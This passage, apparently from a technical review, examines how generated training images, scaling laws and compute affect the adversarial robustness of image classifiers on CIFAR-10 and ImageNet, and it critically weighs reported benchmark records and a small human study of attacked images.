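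The group tested this using BigGAN images in place of real images. They trained networks on a mixture of 99% Gaussian blurs and 1% BigGAN images, then tested them on new BigGAN images. When the 1% covered all ten classes, a WRN-70-16 beat the much smaller ResNet-18 by 17 points, so larger networks do cope better with poor training images. The pseudo-labels need not be perfect either. A WRN-28-10 trained with DDPM images still reached 58.15% when the labeller was only 74.47% accurate.

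These conditions explain how generated images can help, but they don't predict by how much. Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, give a bound. They define a classifier's robustness, Rob, as the average distance from an image to the nearest input that the classifier gets wrong. For a real distribution D, a substitute D̃ with the same mix of classes, and any classifier h,

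$$\big|\mathrm{Rob}(h,\tilde D)-\mathrm{Rob}(h,D)\big| \;\le\; \mathrm{cwd}(D,\tilde D)$$

The right-hand side is the conditional Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance achievable when pairing real images with generated images of the same class. The bound holds because moving an image can't change its distance to the nearest mistake by more than the distance it moved. A substitute distribution therefore helps if a classifier can become robust on it and it lies close to the real one.

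This distance is hard to compute from samples, so Sehwag's group use a proxy. They train a second network, a discriminator, to tell real images from generated ones while an attacker alters both. This is too easy without an attacker: even a four-layer network was right nearly every time for every generator they tried. With an attacker, accuracy falls towards 50% as the permitted change ε grows, and it falls faster when the two distributions are close. Their score, ARC, is the area between the accuracy curve and the 50% line. Unlike FID, ARC correctly ranked generators by how much they helped, and it favoured diffusion models. Its theoretical support is weaker. Sehwag's group prove that the Wasserstein distance is at least four times ARC, so a high ARC is enough to reject a generator, but a low ARC does not guarantee that the distributions are close.

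### A better generator and longer training

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, replaced DDPM with EDM, a 2022 diffusion model that needs only about 20 steps per image, and otherwise kept almost the same training pipeline as Rebuffi's group. They also had EDM generate images of a chosen class, such as frogs, and used that class as the label, so they didn't need a separate classifier to label the images. With a million images, this gave 63.35% robust accuracy, compared with 62.45% for EDM images sampled without a class and labelled afterwards.

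Wang's group trained a WRN-28-10 on a million generated images, with batches of 1,024 and 800 passes, and reached 63.96% robust accuracy. With the same batch size and number of passes, Rebuffi's group reached 60.73% using images from DDPM and 63.05% using photographs. Label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full certainty, accounts for perhaps half a point of Wang's lead. The rest probably comes mostly from the images, which would mean that a million generated images worked better than half a million photographs.

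Wang's group then varied the number of images, with 400 passes and batches of 512:

| Generated images | Robust accuracy at best point | At end of training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 5 million | 64.05% | 64.05% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Half a million generated images are enough to stop robust overfitting, and beyond five million the gains are slight. Wang's group attribute this to the network's limited capacity, but the length of training also limits how many images the network can use. Each pass uses 50,000 images, of which 35,000 are generated, so 400 passes use 14 million generated images, less than a third of a 50-million set.

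Training for longer improved robust accuracy more than adding images did. With 20 million generated images and larger batches, robust accuracy rose from 63.69% after 400 passes to 65.66% after 800, 67.14% after 1,600 and 67.31% after 2,400. Without generated images, going from 400 passes to 800 lowered the best result from 54.57% to 53.13%. Much of the benefit of a huge generated set is therefore that it makes long training worthwhile.

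Wang and colleagues varied image quality by changing the number of sampling steps. Five steps gave an FID of 35.54 and 57.78% robust accuracy, ten gave 2.48 and 62.81%, and twenty gave 1.82 and 63.35%. The five-step figures are doubtful because AutoAttack appears there as weaker than a simpler attack. They conclude that lower FID means better robustness. This holds for one generator sampled in one way, but not more generally. Class-conditional images made in ten steps had a worse FID than unconditional ones made in twenty (2.48 against 1.96) but still gave the better classifier. The reason may be more accurate labels, which FID does not measure.

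Generators trained on outside images help far more. On TinyImageNet, a set of 200 classes drawn from ImageNet, a WRN-28-10 has 21.56% robust accuracy without extra images. Adding a million images from an EDM trained only on TinyImageNet raised this to 23.40%. Adding a million from an EDM trained on all of ImageNet raised it to 31.30%, although the mixing ratio also differed. A generator can get more out of a dataset than adversarial training alone, but it doesn't make up for photographs missing from its training data.

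The CIFAR-10 gains also do not carry over to every dataset. Gowal and colleagues added five million generated images to ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255 on each pixel change, and a large network went from 44.44% to 45.30%. A smaller one gained 0.18 points. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also describes the improvements from earlier attempts on ImageNet as limited.

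Diffusion models may be useful for more than generating images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports consistent gains from training a classifier to align its internal representations with those of a diffusion model.

### The same networks compared

Comparing networks of one size removes the largest confounder from these results. All figures are for CIFAR-10:

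| Network | Model | Extra images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | Carmon2019 | 500K set | 59.53% |
| WRN-28-10 | RST-AWP | 500K set | 60.04% |
| WRN-28-10 | Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | 500K set | 62.76% |
| WRN-28-10 | Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | 100M from DDPM | 63.38% |
| WRN-28-10 | Wang and colleagues | 20M from EDM | 67.31% |
| WRN-70-16 | Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | None | 57.14% |
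| WRN-70-16 | Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | 500K set | 65.87% |
| WRN-70-16 | Rebuffi and colleagues | 1M from DDPM | 64.20% |
| WRN-70-16 | Rebuffi and colleagues | 500K set | 66.56% |
| WRN-70-16 | Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | 100M from DDPM | 66.10% |
| WRN-70-16 | Wang and colleagues | 50M from EDM | 70.69% |

The Rebuffi and 2021 Gowal figures include a further attack, which lowers them by at most 0.06 points.

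The first three rows use the same photographs and differ only in the training recipe. The next step used 100 million DDPM images and 2,000 training passes, but gained only 0.6 points. Wang's model gained another 3.9 points with a new generator, larger batches, more passes and label smoothing.

Comparisons are cleaner on the larger network. Rebuffi's two models differ only in their extra images, and the one trained with photographs scored 2.4 points higher. Gowal's 2021 model and Wang's both trained for 2,000 passes with batches of 1,024. Wang's used half as many generated images but scored 4.6 points higher, most likely because of the quality of the images and their labels, though label smoothing and some smaller settings also differed. Gowal's model scored 66.10% with the same generator as Rebuffi's 64.20% model, but it used more images and trained for longer.

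By 2023, generated images had replaced photographs as extra training data on CIFAR-10 and produced better results. The comparison is uneven because no listed model used Wang's recipe with extra photographs or trained on tens of millions of them.

### Do large synthetic sets inflate the scores?

Pan and Yao ban synthetic data from their FastAT Benchmark. One reason they give is that recent work has shown that massive synthetic datasets can bias robustness estimates upwards. They cite *Rethinking RobustBench* (Pan, Tang and colleagues, 2025), which they both co-authored, and add no new evidence. *Rethinking RobustBench* is more cautious, concluding that current benchmarks "may overestimate true robust generalization".

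Pan's group argue that a generator sampled millions of times will produce near-duplicates of test images, as measured by a network's features, so models in effect train on the test set. They report that synthetic sets resemble the test set more than the original training data does, and that models improve most on the test images with the closest synthetic matches. They also found that training on only the 1% or so of synthetic images most similar to the test set can give robustness comparable to training on all of them.

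The similarity is plausible, but it doesn't show that the results are inflated. The generators behind the CIFAR-10 results never saw the test images. The closest of 50 million samples to any given test image will be closer than the closest of 50,000, even if the generator is perfect, and the same would be true of 50 million new photographs. Rebuffi and colleagues found that 29% of the photographs in the 500K set had a test image as their nearest neighbour, compared with 20% of DDPM's samples. Any classifier is also likely to do best on test images that resemble its training images.

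Wang's figures make the 1% result less striking. Wang's network reached 62.76% with 500,000 images (1% of 50 million) chosen without reference to the test set, against 64.53% with all 50 million. A small share of the images is therefore nearly enough without special selection, at least in short training runs. Choosing the 1% by similarity to the test images also lets the test set influence the training data, which is likely to raise the score.

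A fairer experiment would choose synthetic images by their similarity to one half of the test set and measure robust accuracy on the other half. If the gain disappeared on the second half, Pan's group would be right about near-duplicates. If it remained, the generator would have learned what CIFAR-10 images look like, and the higher scores would reflect real robustness on images of that kind.

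## Where did the gains slow down, and why?

Carmon's, Gowal's and Wang's groups all found that extra images brought diminishing returns, but each slowdown had another possible cause, such as a small network, a short training run or a fixed mixing ratio. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues varied network size, number of images and image quality together, and fitted formulas to the results. They wanted to know why the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was barely above 70% when the best clean accuracy was close to 100%.

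### A formula for the returns

The group trained eight Wide ResNets, with 6 million to 316 million weights, using nearly the same recipe as Wang's group. They made images of seven qualities by running EDM with five different numbers of sampling steps and adding two newer generators. FID ranged from 35.54 for the worst images to 1.65 for the best. Training sets held between 5 million and 100 million images (at most 30 million for three of the seven qualities). With rare exceptions a network saw each image only once, so a larger set also meant longer training. After more than 230 runs, they fitted this formula:

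$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E'$$

L is the TRADES loss on attacked test images, N the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second shrinks as images are added. E′ is the loss that remains however large both become. B′ and E′ depend on image quality:

$$B' = B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\zeta}, \qquad E' = E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\epsilon}$$

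The fitted values are A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24, β = 0.23, ε = 0.16 and ζ = −0.28. Because β is only 0.23, halving the second term takes about 20 times as many images.

Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a line that converts loss into robust accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

For a network with 267 million weights, the size of Wang's WRN-70-16, and the best of the seven generators, the published constants give roughly:

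| Training images | Loss from limited images | Total loss | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0.22 | 0.84 | 63% |
| 100 million | 0.11 | 0.73 | 71% |
| 1 billion | 0.06 | 0.69 | 74% |
| No limit | 0 | 0.62 | 79% |

The accuracies are for a single strong attack and are about a point higher than under AutoAttack. Doubling the number of images from 5 to 10 million adds about 2.4 points, while doubling it from 100 to 200 million adds about 1.2. Most of the loss at 100 million images is E′, which is 0.56 here and can't be reduced by more images or a larger network.

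### Why poor images limit the value of more

Drawing more images from a generator helps a network learn what that generator produces, but it doesn't remove any difference between those images and real photographs. E′ therefore rises with FID in the formula. With unlimited images and an unlimited network, the constants imply a ceiling of about 84% for the best generator. For EDM run with only six steps (FID 14.26), the ceiling is about 70%, which is no better than Wang's group had already achieved.

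The formula fits the very worst images badly, so the group also tried one that covers all seven qualities:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \left(\frac{B}{D} + (Q\cdot\mathrm{FID})^{\kappa/\beta}\right)^{\beta} + E'$$

Inside the large brackets, B/D shrinks as images are added, but the FID term does not. Once B/D is much smaller than the FID term, more images hardly help. With the published constants, the two terms are equal at around 300,000 images for the worst generator and around a billion for the best. The constants are heavily rounded, so these counts are meaningful only as orders of magnitude.

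Image quality also affects how best to divide extra computation between a larger network and a larger training set. If computation increases tenfold, the network should grow about fivefold and the training set only about twofold with the worst images, while both should grow about threefold with good images.

### The record models

According to all the fits, Wang's record model, which scored 70.69%, was too large for its compute budget and had been trained on too few images. Bartoldson's group tested this by training a WRN-82-8 with about the same compute. It has 79 million weights, less than a third as many as Wang's network, so the same compute allows training on over three times as many images. It reached 71.59% under AutoAttack.

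Their largest model, a WRN-94-16 with 366 million weights, reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. It gained three points of robust accuracy over Wang's model but took about seven times as much computation to train, by the group's own rule for counting operations.

The paper gives two sizes for this model's training data, 300 million and 500 million images. The 300 million are different generated images, 100 million from each of the three best generators. The 500 million includes repeats during training, as the group planned one and a half passes through two of the sets and two passes through the third. In practice, one image in eight came from CIFAR-10, so only about 440 million of the images shown were generated, and each CIFAR-10 photograph appeared about 1,250 times.

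Another model trained on the 300 million generated images, using each once, and on no CIFAR-10 photographs. It reached 71.7%, more than Wang's model reached with a mix of real and generated images. The photographs still mattered because the generators had been trained on them.

### The predicted ceiling and what it would cost

With perfect images (an FID of zero), an unlimited network and unlimited training, the first formula levels off at about 90% robust accuracy. The second has a slightly higher minimum loss, 0.52 against 0.48, which converts to about 87%. The predicted limit is therefore near 90%, but the exact figure depends on the formula.

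The required computation becomes prohibitive well before that. With ten attack steps per image, adversarial training takes about nine times as much computation as ordinary training. The record run used a little over 10²¹ arithmetic operations. At 10²⁵, about 7,000 times as many, the first formula predicts accuracy of roughly 80% with images of current quality and 86% with perfect ones. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that human-level accuracy would take about 10³⁰ operations even with unlimited perfect images. That many operations would take 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors of 2024 about 3,000 years.

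The figure of 10³⁰ is extrapolated across nearly nine orders of magnitude, so a small change in an exponent would change it greatly. The prediction that the next few points will take a lot of compute is much safer, because it stays close to the group's actual runs.

### Can people classify the attacked images?

A ceiling below 100% could come from a flaw in the formula or from attacked images that no longer match their labels. To find out, Bartoldson's group showed three members of the research team the attacked versions of the 2,629 test images that their record model got wrong under AutoAttack. Each person chose one of the ten classes and marked their confidence as low or high, then did the same for the unaltered version. GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model that accepts images, also classified the attacked images.

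The three people classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly on average, and GPT-4 classified 44% correctly. The people did 25% better on the unaltered versions, so the attack had made the images harder for them too. The group counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four classifiers got it right, or if one person got it right with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the network because the attack had made, for example, a horse look like a dog. Most of the rest were too unclear to recognize.

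The estimate of 90.46% human accuracy on the whole test set assumes that people would correctly classify all of the other 7,371 images, which the network had classified correctly under attack. The group did not show people those images. They also point out that the attack was aimed at the network, so the figure does not describe how people would do against an attack designed to fool them. Both points make 90.46% an optimistic estimate. The sample was also very small, with three people who knew the dataset and the purpose of the study.

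The close match between human accuracy (90.46%) and the formula's ceiling is suggestive but not strong confirmation. The human figure depends on which images one network failed on, and the second formula gives a lower ceiling. A network could also score higher than humans, because the benchmark would count "horse" as correct for a horse image that had come to look like a dog, although giving that answer would hardly make the network a better classifier.

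The study separates two reasons why scores fall short of 100%. Invalid images account for 727 of the record model's 2,629 errors, or about 7 percentage points. The other 1,902 errors, 19 points, are on images that people or GPT-4 could still classify. The present slowdown is therefore mainly due to cost and method, and invalid images would become the main obstacle only for much better models.

Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid images from the test, which would raise their model's score to 79.49%. This would make models harder to compare, because they identified the images from one model's failures, and an attack on another model would alter the same photographs differently. They also want new attacks limited to changes that preserve the label.

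### Other evidence that scale is not enough

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion shortly before, in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023). They found that larger adversarially trained models did not bring proportionate gains in robustness, whereas scale has dependably improved ordinary training. Their study was smaller and did not model image quality, so it could not separate the effect of poor images from that of limited computation. The two papers are also not fully independent, since Bhavya Kailkhura was an author of both.

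Both studies hold the attacker's effort fixed. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) points out that many attacks also improve when given more computation, which limits what such experiments can show. Certified robustness avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on any attack. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, review networks built so that their class scores cannot change faster than a known rate L as the image changes. The lead of the top class over the runner-up then gives a guaranteed safe distance:

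$$C(x) = \frac{F_y(x) - \max_{j\neq y} F_j(x)}{L\sqrt{2}}$$

Some networks come with a guarantee that no change to an image smaller than a calculated Euclidean distance can alter the prediction. Generated images help these networks too, by as much as 8% in some cases. Brau's group cite a 2025 measurement by Prach and Lampert that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy, so equal gains need exponentially more images. Certified accuracy is measured without running an attack, so the slowdown can't simply be a product of how AutoAttack works.

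Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric account of what remains unsolved. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. For each class, they examined the region where a network is more than 90% confident. They sampled it by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the network was confident enough, then measured how many directions the samples spread out in:

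$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Here the λ's are the variances along the principal directions. If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, d equals k.

Real photographs of one class have a dimension d of about 10. For an ordinary WRN-28-10, d is about 3,060, so the region that the network classifies as "cat" extends in almost every direction and includes vast numbers of images that look like noise. Any photograph of a dog is therefore close to that region, and a small change is enough to move it inside. The term "exponential misalignment" refers to the exponential growth of volume with dimension.

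The group measured 18 networks of varying robustness, including RST-AWP and Bartoldson's. The more robust networks had lower-dimensional regions, though even the best had a dimension of about 250. For RST-AWP, a few samples from the lowest-dimensional classes looked like a dog or a horse, but most still looked like noise.

This is a correlation, and the fixed threshold may account for part of it. Robust networks are usually only 60% to 70% confident about images they classify correctly, so a 90% threshold picks out an unusually small region for them. The theory also doesn't specify how quickly more data should reduce the dimension. It describes how far the best models still are from human perception, but doesn't explain the shape of Bartoldson's curve.

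### Has anyone beaten the record?

RobustBench still ranks Bartoldson's WRN-94-16 first on CIFAR-10, with 73.71% robust accuracy. The MeanSparse entry adds an operation to the same network and scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, but 73.10% under an attack adapted to that operation. In October 2026, more than two years after Bartoldson's result appeared, Brau's group still named it as the best.

Stalder, Grewe and colleagues made a more ambitious challenge in June 2026 with *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*. During both training and use, their method adds random noise to each image, then repeatedly applies a bilateral filter, which smooths the image while preserving its edges. A WRN-82-12 using this method reached 74.32% accuracy under AutoAttack, with about 35% of the training computation of Bartoldson's record model.

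The model's score fell to 73.00%, below the record, under a version of AutoAttack that averages over many random draws. This test is more suitable than standard AutoAttack, which was not designed for networks with fresh noise on every run. The noise makes the network's gradient unreliable, and RobustBench excludes such models for that reason. Clean accuracy was also lower, at 90.12% compared with 93.68% for the record model.

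Even under the stricter attack, the result is about 1.6 points above the 71.41% that Bartoldson's group had reported for the same architecture without the added step, though clean accuracy is 2.9 points lower. On the smaller WRN-28-10, the gain is smaller than it first appears. Stalder's group report 70.9% under the stricter attack, against 64.40% for their own version without noise and filters, but Wang's group had already reached 67.31% with that network. Stalder's group could not explain why their reproduction fell short.

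The claim of better scaling also needs qualification. Stalder's group fitted straight lines to robust accuracy against the logarithm of training computation. Their models start higher but gain 3.25 points for each tenfold increase in computation, compared with 4.21 for earlier work, so their advantage shrinks with scale, as they acknowledge.

Their line for earlier work also shows how uncertain predictions for much larger training runs are. Extended to about 10²⁵ operations, it would reach 90% accuracy, while Bartoldson's formula gives 80% to 86%. Bartoldson's curve is based on far more runs, and accuracy cannot rise in a straight line forever, but nobody has trained a model large enough to show where the rise slows.

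On CIFAR-100, the record is older still. RobustBench ranks Wang's 2023 model first, with 42.67% robust accuracy after training on 50 million generated images. MeanSparse again scores higher under AutoAttack, at 44.78%, but an adapted attack again lowers its score below the leader's, to 42.25%. The record may have stalled only because nobody has used as much compute on CIFAR-100 as Bartoldson's group used on CIFAR-10. The group did not fit its formula to other datasets.

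The ImageNet results can't settle the question either, because 29 of the 30 robust models in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) used no additional training data. The highest robust accuracy among them is 62.12%, when each pixel value can change by up to 4/255. That model also uses MeanSparse and was tested only with AutoAttack, so the figure may be too high.

### The remaining cost in clean accuracy

Robust models also still make more mistakes on unaltered images than ordinary ones. Bunzel compared 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinary classifiers. For the ten most robust models on each dataset, under the ℓ∞ norm, the average gap was:

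| Dataset | Clean accuracy, ten most robust | Best ordinary classifier | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.65% | 99.50% | 5.85 |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.87% | 96.08% | 21.21 |
| ImageNet | 77.94% | 91.00% | 13.06 |

These gaps overstate the loss caused by adversarial training itself, because the best ordinary classifiers use other, often stronger architectures. Bunzel also matched models by architecture, which reduced the average gap across all 98 CIFAR-10 models from 12.0 points to 7.6. However, more than half of the matches use a similar network because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. For example, an ordinary WRN-40-8 stands in for the much larger WRN-70-16.

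A fair comparison would also train the robust and ordinary models on the same images. Carmon's group did this and found a gap of 6.7 points in clean accuracy. Bartoldson's record model has a clean error rate of 6.3%, down from 10.3% for Carmon2019, so larger networks and more images have improved both clean and robust accuracy. Nobody has published the clean accuracy of an ordinary WRN-94-16 trained on the same 300 million images as Bartoldson's model, so the current gap at that scale is unknown.
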